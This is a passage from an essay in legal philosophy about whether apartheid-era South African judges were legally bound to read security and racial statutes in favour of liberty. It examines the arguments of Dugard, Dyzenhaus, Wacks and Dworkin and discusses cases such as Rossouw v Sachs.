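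Dyzenhaus's version of the charge applies even if judges understood positivism correctly. In his 1991 book *Hard Cases in Wicked Legal Systems*, which Albertyn and Davis quote, he argued that positivists who want to persuade judges to abandon the plain fact approach must give them a doctrine of judicial responsibility, meaning an account of why considerations other than the legislators' intentions are legally compelling. He thought positivists could not provide one, because they share the plain fact judge's conception of law, and the Hobbesian argument behind that conception leaves no room for discretion. Positivists may want judges to be less authoritarian, but he thought their theory would have the opposite effect in a wicked legal system.

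Tucker (2013) gives the most direct reply in *The Politics of Legal Positivism*. He argues that most positivists are trying to describe a social institution, and that judges' reactions to a description don't affect whether it is true. If a judge correctly understands that he makes law when existing rules don't settle a case, and responds by deferring even more to Parliament, his deference comes from his political view that judges should not make law. If he has misunderstood the theory, he or whoever misled him is at fault. Tucker finds many of Dyzenhaus's political positions attractive, but does not think they depend on a theory of what law is.

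A positivist can go further and deny that judges must apply every valid law. Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, describes this position, which allows a judge to say, "This law is valid but too unjust to apply", but he does not believe that it solves the problem of unjust law so easily. The position at least shows that a judge needs a further premise to get from "section 17 is valid" to "I must enforce it", and another to then conclude "I must resolve its silences in favour of the police".

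Tucker seems right about the logic. Steyn's view that judges should stay out of Parliament's deliberate policy choices was a political view about their role, compatible with any theory of law or none. But Dugard could accept this and still say that South African judges had in fact learned their deference along with their positivism. Dyzenhaus's complaint also still partly holds, because telling judges that they have a choice does not give them a legal reason to choose liberty.

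### Were the values neutral?

Albertyn and Davis, a law professor and a High Court judge writing in 2010, admire the lecture and accept most of its premises. They object that Dugard did not apply his realism consistently. He used it to show that the judges' supposed neutrality concealed a bias, but then treated the common law's liberal values as neutral. A realist should also have asked whose interests those values served.

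They extend the argument to private law, which covers areas such as property, contract and the family. They draw on the American legal realist Robert Hale, who argued that contracts depend on state coercion even when both sides seem free. The law lets owners withhold what they own, so people who need it have to accept the owner's terms, and the state then enforces the bargain. White South Africans held most of the country's economic power, and they kept it after everyone gained the vote. A court could protect that power by applying ordinary common-law rules, without any apartheid statute.

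Family law is their plainest example. The common law gave a husband "marital power" over his wife's person and property, and a man could not be convicted of raping his wife. Legislation ended both rules only in 1993. These rules make it hard to believe that the common law protected liberty and equality until Parliament spoiled it after 1948.

Dyzenhaus had once used a similar argument to defend Steyn. In *Edwin Cameron and the politics of legal space*, he recalls replying, as a young Marxist lecturer, to Cameron's 1982 critique. He compared Steyn with Oliver Schreiner, the liberal judge who would ordinarily have become Chief Justice in his place. He argued that Schreiner gave legal form to the interests of English-speaking white capitalists, and that Steyn did the same for a rising class of Afrikaner nationalists. In his view, each judge was faithful to his own conception of freedom and dignity,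 and there was no way to choose between them. Two years later he showed a longer version to his supervisor at Oxford, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked him which of the judges he thought was right. Dyzenhaus realised that he thought the liberal judges were right but had no idea how to defend that view.

The best reply to Albertyn and Davis starts from their concession that Dugard was not concerned with private law. He was looking for principles that limit what the state may do to people, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest. A rule against detention without trial can be good even if the same body of law also contained marital power, and it can be useful to a detainee without being neutral between political outlooks.

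Albertyn and Davis supply some evidence for this themselves. They cite the historian E. P. Thompson's finding that law in eighteenth-century England served the ruling class but also restrained it, so that the government sometimes lost in court. In South Africa, lawyers combined a literal reading of the pass laws with appeals to supposedly neutral values, and in the early 1980s they won two important cases on the right of African workers and their wives to live in towns. These lawyers had good tactical reasons not to tell a conservative judge that all law is politics, and Albertyn and Davis joke that Dworkin was a more useful ally in court than the realist Karl Llewellyn.

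This reply supports Dugard's use of the values, but not the claim that they were neutral. The common law contained both the right to a hearing and a husband's power over his wife, and somebody had to decide that only the first belonged to its "enlightened" heritage. Dugard chose correctly, but he needed a moral or political argument for his choice and could not rely on the age of the tradition.

### A choice without a duty

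The review of Dugard's memoir compares his theory of judging with the one Dworkin was developing at about the same time. Dyzenhaus, who took Dugard's jurisprudence course in 1979, says that Dugard "was no Dworkinian". Dworkin thought that even a hard case has a right answer, determined by the moral principles implicit in the law, and that the judge has a duty to find it. Dugard thought that the law did not constrain judges in controversial cases and that they had discretion to decide as they saw best. His left-wing students liked this view because it let them accuse the judges of making a choice while pretending they had none.

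But that is an accusation of dishonesty, or at least of poor self-knowledge, and a judge could escape it by being frank. Suppose Ogilvie Thompson had said in *Rossouw* that section 17 left the question of books open, that he therefore had to choose, and that he cared more about the security of the state than about a detainee's boredom. He would have adopted Dugard's first remedy in full and ignored the second, but if the law left him free to choose, he would not have broken any legal duty. Dugard could have criticised his choice and Steyn's admirers would have defended it, but their dispute would have been about politics.

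Dugard might answer that judges had a duty to consider the traditional values, though not to reach any particular result. A judge who never thought about liberty would have breached this duty, but Ogilvie Thompson did not clearly do so, since he remarked on how vitally the case concerned the liberty of the individual before he decided it for the police.

A stronger answer is that the values bound judges. The presumption in *R v Sachs* was a rule, so a judge who found two reasonable meanings in a statute and chose the harsher one made a legal mistake. But on this view judges never had the free choice that Dugard's realism gave them. Dyzenhaus eventually gave up the idea of free choice so that he could maintain that judges had a duty to favour liberty.

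## Dyzenhaus: the presumptions were already binding law

If judges had a legal duty to favour liberty, the judge who decided *Rossouw v Sachs* for the police made a mistake of law, and did not merely use his discretion in a way that liberals disliked. Edwin Cameron's 1982 critique of Chief Justice Steyn rested on something like this view. Dyzenhaus attacked the critique that same year but has since spent much of his career arguing that Cameron was right.

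### Cameron's critique of Steyn

In his later account of the debate, Dyzenhaus describes two charges that Cameron, then 29, made against Steyn. Cameron accused Steyn of chauvinism for trying to strip out the English elements of South African law and leave only the Roman-Dutch ones, and for consistently supporting the government's racial policies in his judgments. He also accused Steyn of executive-mindedness for writing or joining judgments that let the government act as it liked against whatever it considered a threat to security. The two charges are probably connected. The rules for reading statutes had come to South Africa with English law, so a judge who regarded English law as an intrusion had less reason to respect the presumptions.

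Cameron called Steyn "a man of formidable intellect and of autonomous conviction" and did not suggest that he took orders. He thought that these qualities had made the damage worse. Fowkes argues in *On being a lawyer in South Africa* that Cameron's real target was the profession that revered Steyn. Steyn was able, rigorous and independent, as his admirers believed, but this did not make him a great judge.

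Near the end of the article, Cameron conceded that his criticisms assumed that human freedom and dignity are valuable in themselves and that judges have a special responsibility to protect them. He doubted that he could prove these assumptions, but he challenged Steyn's defenders to show either that these values were misconceived or that Steyn had been faithful to them.

Dyzenhaus, a junior lecturer who had just finished two years as an army conscript, took up both challenges. He argued that Steyn had been as faithful to freedom and dignity as the liberal judge Schreiner, but that Steyn was faithful to the freedom and dignity of the Afrikaner people. Dyzenhaus relied on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), which he took to show that modern moral philosophy cannot decide between rival conceptions like these.

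Positivists and realists both held that judges have discretion in hard cases. Dyzenhaus noticed that Cameron instead expected judges to show that the relevant law, seen in its best moral light, fully supported their answers. By that standard, a judge who ignores the presumptions has failed at his legal task, whatever his politics.

Dyzenhaus gave up this reply after Dworkin asked in 1984 which judges were right, but he could not yet defend his own answer. He still believed that reason could not settle a conflict between ultimate values, so his preference for the liberal judges looked merely political. And because Steyn was a highly competent lawyer, comparing his judgments with Schreiner's seemed likely to show only that good lawyers disagree. Dyzenhaus has since tried to solve this legal problem, hoping that the solution will also help solve the moral one.

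### The common law approach

By 1991, when he published *Hard Cases in Wicked Legal Systems*, Dyzenhaus had found an alternative to the plain fact approach in the work of the few judges who resisted it. He called this alternative the common law approach. In a conference paper that year, he explained that these judges read a statute as if Parliament had meant it to fit certain common-law values, chiefly fairness, reasonableness, natural justice and equality. They did not have to believe that Parliament had really meant this.

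Judges who follow the orthodox method turn to the presumptions last, but a common law judge uses the values behind them from the start to interpret the statute's words. The Cape court did much the same in *Rossouw* when it started from the detainee's ordinary rights and asked what section 17 had taken away.

Dyzenhaus finds the same approach in a dissent in *Schermbrucker v Klindt* (1965). The Appellate Division held, by three to two, that a court could not order the police to produce a detainee so that it could investigate allegations of torture. Judge Rumpff, dissenting, quoted the American evidence scholar J. H. Wigmore, who wrote that the demand for a person's testimony comes from the whole community and that society would dissolve if the process of justice kept stopping. Cameron says that in *Schermbrucker*, *Rossouw* and another case on the 90-day law, the judges could have read ambiguous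 statutes in ways that protected detainees but rejected those readings. Dyzenhaus had to show further that judges were required to adopt such readings.

Dyzenhaus argues that Parliament's authority to make law is conditional, because statutes are justified only if they are "the kinds of statutes a democratic legislature would pass". Plain fact judges defer to Parliament because of this authority, but any judge who relies on it must also accept the political principles it depends on and use them to interpret what Parliament enacted. On this view, judges have no discretion to set liberty and equal treatment aside, because these principles are among the reasons why statutes are binding.

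Taken literally, this condition seems to deprive the pass laws of all authority, since a legislature answerable to black voters would hardly have enacted them, but Dyzenhaus needed a reason to read them narrowly. Etienne Mureinik, one of his jurisprudence teachers, had a more usable version. According to de Ville's *Deference and Différance* (2006), Mureinik argued that courts should presume that Parliament wanted certain fundamental principles protected unless it clearly indicated otherwise. Dyzenhaus prefers this "theory of legislation" to Dworkin's theory, which requires judges to find moral principles in the existing legal order. Apartheid had left too few of them there, but Mureinik's principles come partly from an ideal legal order to which any actual one must aspire.

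This solves one problem but creates another, because a judge could look up *R v Sachs* in the law reports but not an ideal legal order. The more Dyzenhaus relies on that ideal, the harder it is to say that the presumptions were *already* law in South Africa, and the more his position resembles Dugard's, since Dugard also had to choose the good parts of a mixed tradition.

### Overriding what Parliament intended

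The hardest passage to defend in the 1991 paper is Dyzenhaus's claim that a common law judge may push interpretation to its limits, "overriding even very clearly expressed plain facts as to legislative intention".

In *R v Sachs*, the judges stated the presumption of liberty together with a limit, that a judge may not override a statute's clear words. If the presumption was binding law, so was the limit, and a judge who used the presumption against clear words would have broken the rule he claimed to be applying.

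Dyzenhaus has a partial defence, because the words of an Act can allow more than one reading even when the legislators' intention is obvious. In *Hurley*, for example, the government plainly wanted to stop the courts from reviewing detentions under section 29, but the judges read the ouster clause as not covering unlawful detentions. Their reading defeated the government's intention but still gave every word of the clause a meaning. If Dyzenhaus meant only this kind of reading, his view is compatible with *R v Sachs*, and such readings are still interpretation, though of an aggressive kind.

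Judges in democracies do the same. Dyzenhaus cites a 2019 decision in which the UK Supreme Court held, by four to three, that an ouster clause did not prevent it from reviewing a tribunal's errors of law. Richard Ekins, an Oxford law professor, responded that the judges should lose their posts. Dyzenhaus finds this astonishing, since common lawyers have long read such clauses this way.

But the defence does not fit the whole passage. Parliament expresses its intentions mainly in its Acts, so "very clearly expressed" suggests clear statutory words. Dyzenhaus also says that common law judges read statutes as if they were meant to fit the values even when it is very difficult to make this *appear* to be so, which is different from finding out whether it is so. Suppose an Act said that the Minister may ban any person without a hearing. A judge who held that the Minister must hear the person first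 would be replacing those words rather than finding a second meaning in them. Even *Ngwevela*, the best precedent for a right to be heard, would be against him, because under it Parliament can expressly exclude a hearing.

De Ville attributes a more careful position to Dyzenhaus, in which judges presume that the fundamental principles apply unless Parliament explicitly excludes them. If Parliament does so, the judge accepts the exclusion but concludes that the provision is an exercise of arbitrary power and not law. This is more faithful to the statute's wording, but it conflicts with parliamentary sovereignty. Kaufman (2023), reviewing Dyzenhaus's 2022 book *The Long Arc of Legality*, makes the related objection that judges have no room to steer a law in a moral direction when it is clear but unjust.

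Dyzenhaus did consider what a judge should do then. McCormick's *Judging the Judges, Judging Ourselves*, a review of Dyzenhaus's book of the same title about the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's hearing on lawyers, collects several suggestions from the book. A judge could apply the statute as Parliament intended but state in the judgment that it was incompatible with the rule of law, or he could declare that it was so plainly not law that he could not adjudicate on it. Dyzenhaus thought that judges who insisted on legal standards would have made the government choose between respecting some of those standards and giving up the pretence of ruling by law, which would have embarrassed it abroad.

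McCormick approvingly calls this "a blueprint for judicial civil disobedience". The label conflicts with Dyzenhaus's view, because civil disobedience means breaking the law and he holds that these judges would have been following it. It seems to fit a judge who refuses to treat a clear Act as law, but not one who reads an ambiguous section in favour of liberty or applies an Act while criticising it. In *Limits of Judicial Fidelity to Law*, Goldsworthy (2011) warns modern judges who invoke the rule of law against other institutions that it binds them too, and that in practice only their own intellectual honesty keeps them to it. A judge who made a clear statute appear to say something else would be intellectually dishonest, however good his reasons.

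### Justification and the apartheid state

In his later work, Dyzenhaus relies less on what a democratic legislature would pass and more on what the state owes to each person it governs. The tenth chapter of the second edition of *Hard Cases in Wicked Legal Systems* (2010) takes its title from Mureinik's phrase "culture of justification". Mureinik introduced the phrase in 1994 to describe what South Africa's new interim constitution, with its bill of rights, should bring about. Moller (2019), in *Justifying the culture of justification*, defines it as the idea that courts should ensure that every state act affecting a person is substantively justifiable.

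Apartheid judges had no bill of rights to enforce, but Dyzenhaus argues that any state which claims to govern by law has already taken on a duty to justify its acts. A person on whom an official exercises power may ask, "But, how can that be law for me?", and the official must have an answer. Under the test Kaufman quotes from Dyzenhaus, an adequate answer must preserve the person's place as a free and equal member of the community of legal subjects. An official who answers only that Parliament put the person in an inferior class fails this test.

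De Ville explains that Dyzenhaus wants courts to pay respectful attention to the reasons an official gave, or could have given, and to ask whether those reasons can support the decision, not whether the court would have decided the same way. In *Rossouw*, this approach would have left the police some room to restrict a detainee's reading if they could defend the restriction. But Ogilvie Thompson had a reason to offer for them, which was that the detention was meant to make the detainee speak. The approach therefore cannot settle the case until we know which reasons are acceptable. Dyzenhaus would presumably say that a person's equal standing before the law rules out Ogilvie Thompson's reason.

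Eleftheriadis (2024), in *Can that be law for me?*, a sympathetic review of the 2022 book, doubts that this question can establish what Dyzenhaus wants it to. Somebody who thinks that law is only a matter of fact will take it as a request for information, which an official can answer by saying that Parliament enacted section 17 in 1963 and that it applies to anyone the police detain under it. To show that this answer is inadequate, Dyzenhaus needs the further premise that one person may not dominate another without justification. Eleftheriadis accepts the premise, and it is hard to reject. But while it shows that the state wronged Sachs if it had no good reason for taking away his books, it does not settle whether the state also acted unlawfully.

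Dyzenhaus has a better argument that the values were part of South African law, based on his description of the apartheid state. In what he calls a rule-of-law state, officials answer to courts under both the statutes that empower them and legal principles that protect individuals. He classes apartheid South Africa as a "perverse variant" of such a state. All its inhabitants lived under the same general law, but the racial statutes made vast exceptions to it and gave the black majority an inferior status in almost every part of life. Equality before the law survived as an abstract ideal. A black South African was therefore a second-class citizen in a specifically legal sense, with full standing for some purposes and inferior standing for others. A lawyer could use the full standing to challenge the inferior standing.

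Dyzenhaus contrasts South Africa with Nazi Germany, where Ernst Fraenkel practised law in Berlin until 1938. Fraenkel called Nazi Germany a "dual state", because ordinary law applied only until an official decided that the interests of the Nazi Party required something else. Dyzenhaus thinks that nobody could be a human rights lawyer there. He adds that South Africa came close to this at times, when Parliament explicitly denied people equal treatment or barred the courts from reviewing what officials did to them.

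If equal treatment was the general rule and discrimination an exception that needed a statute, then a judge who stretched a racial Act beyond its words was enlarging the exception without Parliament's authority. This accounts well for *R v Abdurahman*, and a judge can accept it without a theory about ideal legal orders. It is less persuasive for the later years. Dyzenhaus himself says that the special regimes dominated the lives of most of the population, so one could reasonably ask why they should count as the exception.

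Dyzenhaus answers that some equality belongs to law as such. *Dignity in Administrative Law* (Dyzenhaus, 2019) compares apartheid's "wicked" legal system with Canada's good one and argues that both show, in different ways, a core of equal legal dignity in any state governed by law. In another review of *The Long Arc of Legality*, Zipursky (2025) quotes the book's statement that the principles are internal to law because "no legal order worthy of the name could fail to instantiate them". The phrase "worthy of the name" is a problem because it lets Dyzenhaus disqualify any counterexample. Kaufman says he cannot tell what it means for equality and liberty to be "internal" to law, or what depends on it.

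The claim is easier to believe for a detainee's access to the courts than for racial equality. A court that cannot hear a detainee cannot find out whether the police are breaking the law, so in a sense Rumpff's dissent in *Schermbrucker* defended something that courts need in order to work. But a court can hold orderly trials, hearing both sides and giving reasons, about whether somebody lived in an area that the Group Areas Act had reserved for another race. The Act would still be unjust, but this is difficult to show from the nature of law alone.

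### Can a good legal argument be a fake one?

This leaves the problem that troubled Dyzenhaus in 1984. A skilled judge can use an Act's wording, its purpose and the precedents to build a case for the government that looks as legally sound as the case for the detainee. If so, the law does not settle the matter, and the judge's choice is political.

Dyzenhaus now answers that the government's case is "faux legal reasoning". It follows the forms of legal argument, and may do so brilliantly, but is meant to undermine legality. He finds such reasoning in Steyn and in Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who argued in the last years of the Weimar Republic that the executive was the guardian of the constitution.

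Dyzenhaus gives a good South African example of an argument that is correct in form but fraudulent in substance. In the 1950s the government tried three times to take Coloured voters off the common roll, which the constitution allowed only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. The Appellate Division blocked the first two attempts. The government then enlarged the upper house until it had a two-thirds majority, and the court upheld the third attempt, with only Schreiner dissenting. He reasoned that purpose can be crucial when a legislature plans "to do indirectly what the legislature has no power to do directly". In Cameron's paraphrase, the court had to decide whether there was a trick, not how well the conjuror had hidden it.

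Another example is Rhodesia, whose white minority government unlawfully declared independence from Britain in 1965 and continued to detain an opponent, Daniel Madzimbamuto. Chief Justice Hugh Beadle upheld the government's power to detain him, insisting that judges merely "declare" the law and do not "enforce" it. The Privy Council in London held that the regime's measures had no legal force. Dyzenhaus criticises the Oxford philosopher John Finnis for supporting the Rhodesian court's conclusion, and groups him with Steyn and Schmitt.

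In both disputes a critic can name the rule the government was evading. In South Africa it was the two-thirds requirement, and in Rhodesia the constitution from which the judges drew their own powers. Steyn's ordinary cases on racial and security statutes are harder for Dyzenhaus, because Parliament had the power both to pass those statutes and to exclude the presumptions, so the government did not need to evade any rule.

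The charge also fits badly with what Cameron said about Steyn, because a judge who sincerely follows his own sense of justice is not trying to undermine legality, at least as he understands it. The charge fits Ogilvie Thompson even less well. Fowkes notes that in 1972 Ogilvie Thompson acquitted the Anglican Dean of Johannesburg, Gonville ffrench-Beytagh, of charges under the Terrorism Act, and that Cameron read the judgment as a student and later credited it with preparing the way for his own legal activism.

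Dyzenhaus could reply that he means the tendency of the reasoning, not the judge's motives. But then he needs to define legality to show what the reasoning undermines. He says that it includes equality before the law and other fundamental principles that go beyond enacted law. Steyn's defenders deny that these principles had that status when Parliament had made its policy clear. As a reply to them, Dyzenhaus's argument that Steyn's reasoning is fake is circular, because it assumes what he set out to show, that they are wrong. Cameron was more candid in his article, where he stated his moral assumption and admitted that he might not be able to prove it.

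Eleftheriadis finds a similar difficulty in the book as a whole. Dyzenhaus calls statutes that judges cannot reconcile with legality "illegal laws". Eleftheriadis objects that one standard cannot both determine whether something is law and measure how good a law it is. If law cannot exist without legality, a statute that lacks legality is not law, and so cannot be a bad law.

Dyzenhaus can appeal to experience to break the circle. He describes a legal order as a laboratory in which a society works out which norms should be compulsory, and says that life under public law has given us grounds for confidence in values like Cameron's. Reasoning such as Steyn's damages the laboratory because it stops people from challenging what the state does to them. What happened to detainees whom no court could see is evidence for this argument. Eleftheriadis points out, however, that a laboratory is useful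 because it tests for truths that do not depend on what the experimenters do, so the comparison brings back the independent moral standards that Dyzenhaus hoped to do without. Even if experience has since vindicated the values, that does not make them binding law in 1964.

If the Cape court's reading of section 17 was reasonable, Ogilvie Thompson broke his own court's rule from *R v Sachs*. A critic of *Rossouw* can make that argument without a theory of what makes an order worthy of the name of law.

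## Wacks: such readings were either bad law or concealed disobedience

A judge who accepts that the law contains principles as well as rules must still work out what those principles are. Raymond Wacks, a South African law professor and follower of Dworkin, concluded in "Judges and Injustice" (*South African Law Journal*, 1984) that in South Africa they were the principles of apartheid. If so, a judge who read racial and security statutes in favour of liberty was either getting the law wrong or disobeying it. Dugard replied in the same volume, and Wacks answered him.

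In *Complicity or Complacency?*, Wacks (2024) revisits his reasoning. He had first rejected the positivist view that judges may choose freely when the rules do not settle a case. Without that freedom, a judge in a hard case has to apply whatever principles the legal system supports, and Wacks thought this system was essentially repressive. A judge who could not reconcile his conscience with its law could protest, lie or resign. Wacks saw resignation as the only remaining option, because he doubted that protests would do any good and thought that lies would achieve little once Parliament had taken so many questions away from the courts.

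This creates a dilemma for a liberal judge who reads a racial Act narrowly and says the law requires that reading. If he believes what he says, he has misunderstood South African law, because the principles that best explain it are those of white supremacy. If he does not believe it, he is refusing to apply the law and hiding the refusal behind a legal argument. Wacks never disputed that some judges drew on liberal common-law principles and did justice with them, but he denied that many of those principles gave a realistic picture of the legal system.

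Steyn's admirers could have welcomed Wacks's conclusion, but he did not share their respect for Parliament's policy and thought the statutes wicked. He also argued from Dworkin's theory, which liberals admired. Dyzenhaus notes that human rights lawyers in South Africa claimed Dworkin as an inspiration for their work.

### Fit and justification

On Dworkin's theory, a judge in a hard case looks for the principles that show the existing law in its best moral light and gives the answer that follows from them. Dyzenhaus explains that Dworkin compared possible answers by fit, which is how much of the relevant law (statutes and precedents) an answer is consistent with, and by justification, which is how good a moral case the principles make for that law. Dworkin gave justification more weight, so a judge should prefer sounder principles even if worse ones fit more of the law.

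Two competing principles could decide whether the detainee in *Rossouw v Sachs* was entitled to books. The first is that a detainee keeps every common-law right that Parliament has not removed. It fits the rule in *R v Sachs*, the decision in *Ngwevela* and most of ordinary criminal procedure. The second is that the government may do whatever it thinks necessary to protect white rule. It fits the aims of the 90-day law, the Group Areas Act and the pass laws much better than the first does, and by 1984 there was a great deal of law like that.

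Joseph Raz, a leading positivist, objected in 1985 that Dworkin's theory would apparently oblige a judge in South Africa "to use his power to extend Apartheid". Critics like Raz saw this as a reason to reject the theory, but Wacks accepted both the theory and this consequence.

But Wacks's argument seems too weak for his conclusion. He claims that the liberal principles fit *less well* than their rivals, and given the weight Dworkin puts on justification, a morally better principle can win with a worse fit. Wacks needs the liberal principles to fit so badly that they are ruled out altogether. He does say that principles from a different legal or political order had displaced many of them, which he finds unsurprising because the common law evolves. He also thinks that in South Africa, what Dworkin calls a community's morality could only have meant the morality of the dominant group.

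The presumption of liberty always gave way to clear words, so it is hard to show that statutes displaced it. A country's rules for inheritance without a will remain law even if nearly everyone makes a will. In the same way, Parliament could pass many Acts that plainly took away liberty without changing the rule for unclear ones. Two years after Wacks wrote, the Appellate Division still treated such rules as law, holding in *Hurley* that an ouster clause did not protect unlawful detentions.

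Wacks can answer that he was describing the system as a whole, and that it misdescribes apartheid law to treat the rules about most people's homes, jobs and movements as exceptions to a general principle of liberty. That seems right, but a judge deciding about a detainee's books needs only a rule for unclear statutes, which he can apply without supposing that it explains the pass laws. Only a judge who follows Dworkin must first find principles that justify the whole system.

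### Dugard's reply and Mureinik's theory

Dugard's main point, as Wacks reports it, was that the apartheid statutes did not form a complete legal system and that judges had to read them in light of the common law. Judges could review officials' decisions for natural justice and test regulations for reasonableness. No statute or common-law rule required them to decide cases by the "principles of separate development" or the spirit of the Afrikaner nation, and Dugard thought this distinguished South Africa from Nazi Germany.

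He then argued that the charge of lying applied instead to a judge who let the morality of the white group guide him. Such a judge misrepresented the law by relying on principles that neither statute nor common law recognised.

This was a firmer position than Dugard had taken in his 1971 lecture, which apparently left a judge free to decide against liberty when a statute had a gap. To call the other judge a liar, he had to hold that the law barred judges from deciding on certain grounds. The charge works well against a judge who appeals to the interests of the *volk*, but less well against Ogilvie Thompson, who appealed to the purpose of the detention law, which courts had always accepted as a guide to a statute's meaning.

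In his rejoinder, Wacks cited Dugard's own remark that there was "a strange duality" in a system where judges could interpret repressive laws by liberal principles, and took the strangeness as a sign that something was wrong with Dugard's account. He added that they were arguing about an unrepresentative minority of cases, since in the overwhelming majority of race and security cases the statute was clear, and even where it was not, judges seldom decided for liberty.

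If most of the statutes were clear, the presumptions could not do much good overall, but this does not settle what a judge should do with an unclear one. The rarity of liberal judgments is more relevant, at least for a follower of Dworkin, because decisions like *Rossouw* became part of the law that a judge's principles had to fit. I would still not infer much from it, because Dworkin thought judges could get the law wrong, and the government had been appointing judges likely to take its side.

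Forty years later, Wacks admits that his claim about fit was "more of an assertion than an argument". He suggests that Dugard's argument may have been normative while his own was largely descriptive. A follower of Dworkin cannot really reconcile the two positions this way, because Dworkin holds that nobody can say what the law is in a hard case without deciding which principles would best justify it.

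Etienne Mureinik wrote about the same problem in his 1988 essay "Dworkin and Apartheid", which Wacks cites when describing judges who can no longer do justice because Parliament has removed their jurisdiction or annulled their decisions. Mureinik's presumption that Parliament respects fundamental principles suggests a way around the dispute over fit, because the number of discriminatory Acts does not weaken the presumption. Each Act excludes those principles only as far as its own terms go, and the presumption applies again to the next Act.

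### Dworkin's changing answer

Wacks took his list of options from Dworkin, who had considered the problem in the 1978 edition of *Taking Rights Seriously*. Dworkin imagined a judge who finds that the established law clearly gives one side a legal right that conflicts with somebody's moral rights. The legal right is a genuine reason to decide one way, and morality is a reason to decide the other way. How much the legal right matters depends on how just or wicked the system is. According to Dyzenhaus, Dworkin thought the judge could lie about what the legal rights were, resign, or stay and appeal openly to morality, hoping against the odds that this would work as well as a lie. Dworkin wanted philosophers to report the conflict accurately and leave the judge to decide whether to lie, rather than build the lie into their theory of law.

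Hart attacked this answer in 1982. He read Dworkin as conceding that the soundest theory of a wicked legal system might include ideas such as "blacks are less worthy of concern than whites". If so, Hart argued, Dworkin could only say that good law has a moral justification and evil law does not, which every positivist already accepts.

Dworkin replied with the example of an employer who promises a friend, who also works for him, that he will fire another employee. To work out what he has promised, one may have to consider the flawed idea of friendship behind the promise. Whether he has any reason to keep it is a separate question, which depends on why promises bind people at all. Likewise, a judge might need repugnant principles to work out what a wicked law requires, but those principles would not give him a reason to enforce it. Dworkin later described what a law requires as a question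 about the "grounds" of law, and whether a judge has reason to enforce it as a question about its "force".

Dworkin also changed the options he gave judges. If the legal system as a whole was illegitimate, a judge could declare an unjust law invalid, but if it was legitimate on the whole, the judge should accept that the law was valid and refuse to apply it. His example in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) was the Fugitive Slave Acts, which required judges in the northern American states to send escaped slaves back to slavery. He thought the American system was legitimate enough to give the slaveholders' claims some moral force, but that the argument from human rights was stronger, so the Acts were valid law but too unjust to enforce.

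South Africa's place in this scheme is unclear. Dworkin suggested in 2010 that a government is illegitimate towards a person if it does not recognise, even in the abstract, the equal importance of that person's fate. On Dyzenhaus's account, equality before the law survived in South Africa as such an abstract ideal, while the statutes denied it in most areas of life.

Separating the grounds of law (what makes something law) from its force (whether judges should enforce it) helps Dworkin against Hart more than it helps Dugard against Wacks. If the principles of apartheid really determined what an unclear statute meant, a judge who ruled for liberty would be refusing to enforce the law rather than interpreting it. The refusal might be right, but on Dworkin's view the judge should say that he is refusing.

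A footnote to Dworkin's reply is more useful to Dugard. It distinguishes explaining a series of political decisions from justifying them. White supremacy may explain why Parliament passed the Group Areas Act, but Dworkin thought that a proposition cannot justify anything if it offends our ideas of what even a bad moral principle must be like. He expected this requirement to exclude many repugnant propositions. In one example, a statute in a Nazi-like system gives only Aryans a remedy in contract disputes with Jews, and an Aryan asks the court to favour him by analogy in a negligence or injury dispute. Dworkin thought the judge could and should refuse. If the requirement also excludes white supremacy as a justification, the liberal principles in *Rossouw* lose their main rival.

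Dyzenhaus objects that a legislature could remove this protection simply by extending the discriminatory statute to the other area of law. Apartheid's defenders could also have offered the judge the idea of "separate development", under which each nation would supposedly be free to govern itself. That at least looks like a moral principle, but it fits the statutes badly, because an all-white Parliament wrote them and gave Africans inferior rights. Wacks could therefore choose either separate development, despite its poor fit, or white supremacy, which fits the law but hardly counts as a justification.

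### Lying and open refusal

The other half of the dilemma concerns the judge who does not believe his own reading. Ellmann traces the term "judicial lying" to Wacks's article. A judge lies in this sense if he states that the law requires a result when he believes it does not. Ellmann's own example is a false finding of fact, in which a judge in Nazi Germany saves the Jews before him from execution by untruthfully finding that they are not Jews.

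Ellmann thinks this judge would commit a moral wrong by breaking his oath, but that saving the victims would outweigh it. He argues that most people believe conditions in Nazi Germany justified killing to change them, so it is hard to say that those conditions could never justify lying. His argument covers only lies told to prevent something about as bad as the persecution of the Jews, and he does not try to show that South African judges were in that position.

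A judge's lie can also do harm in later cases. Ellmann points out that reasoning that saves one Jew by finding that he is not a Jew may help to condemn others who do not fit the terms of the ruling. A false ruling about the law carries a similar risk, because later judges may rely on it in good faith.

Wacks finds civil disobedience more palatable. The judge announces that he will not apply the law in a particular case and accepts the risk of punishment. He probably breaks his oath too, but he hides nothing, and the people who would have to punish him must examine their own consciences. A judge who follows Dworkin's recommendation to call a slave law valid but refuse to enforce it is practising civil disobedience.

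Hart had argued for similar candour in 1958. He believed that a post-war German court had pretended that certain Nazi statutes had never been law so that it could convict a woman who had relied on them when she informed on her husband. He would have preferred the legislature to pass an openly retroactive law, so that everybody could see which moral principle it was sacrificing. Hart relied on a flawed report of the case, since the court had not declared the statutes invalid, but this does not affect his argument about candour.

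Ellmann is mainly interested in judges who keep their oaths and look for whatever justice the existing law allows, as the court did in *S v Govender*, a 1982 eviction case. He thinks South African judges could accomplish a good deal this way, because the common law survived alongside the statutes and the courts were reluctant to find that Parliament had overridden it.

If he is right, the dilemma leaves out the most important group of judges. A judge who sincerely reads an unclear Act in favour of liberty is not lying, so Wacks has to show that the judge is wrong about the law. Wacks's accusation of disguised disobedience therefore depends on his argument about fit, which he admits he did not work out.

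Some judges also had a lawful way to avoid a terrible result and did not take it. In *With the benefit of hindsight*, Dyzenhaus recalls the trial of Andrew Zondo, a 19-year-old soldier of the African National Congress who planted a mine that killed five people in a shopping centre in 1985. The death penalty was mandatory unless the judge found mitigating circumstances, which could include youth. The judge, a liberal on the most liberal bench in the country, sentenced Zondo to death. People can disagree about whether he weighed the facts correctly, but he could have spared Zondo's life without lying.

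### The antislavery judges

In *Justice Accused* (1975), the American law professor Robert Cover studied American judges before the Civil War who personally opposed slavery. Ellmann quotes his finding that when their moral duties conflicted with their institutional ones, they "almost uniformly applied the legal rules". They were also very reluctant to adopt new legal doctrines that might have let them decide some of these cases by choosing between two readings of the law instead of between law and morality.

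The judges Cover studied suggest that Wacks was worrying about the rarer failing. They did not read their consciences into the law and, if anything, found less freedom in it than it contained. A judge who says the law leaves him no choice, when he can see another reasonable reading, also misreports the law. Cover's finding does not show that these judges were insincere, since they may have persuaded themselves that the alternatives were bad law.

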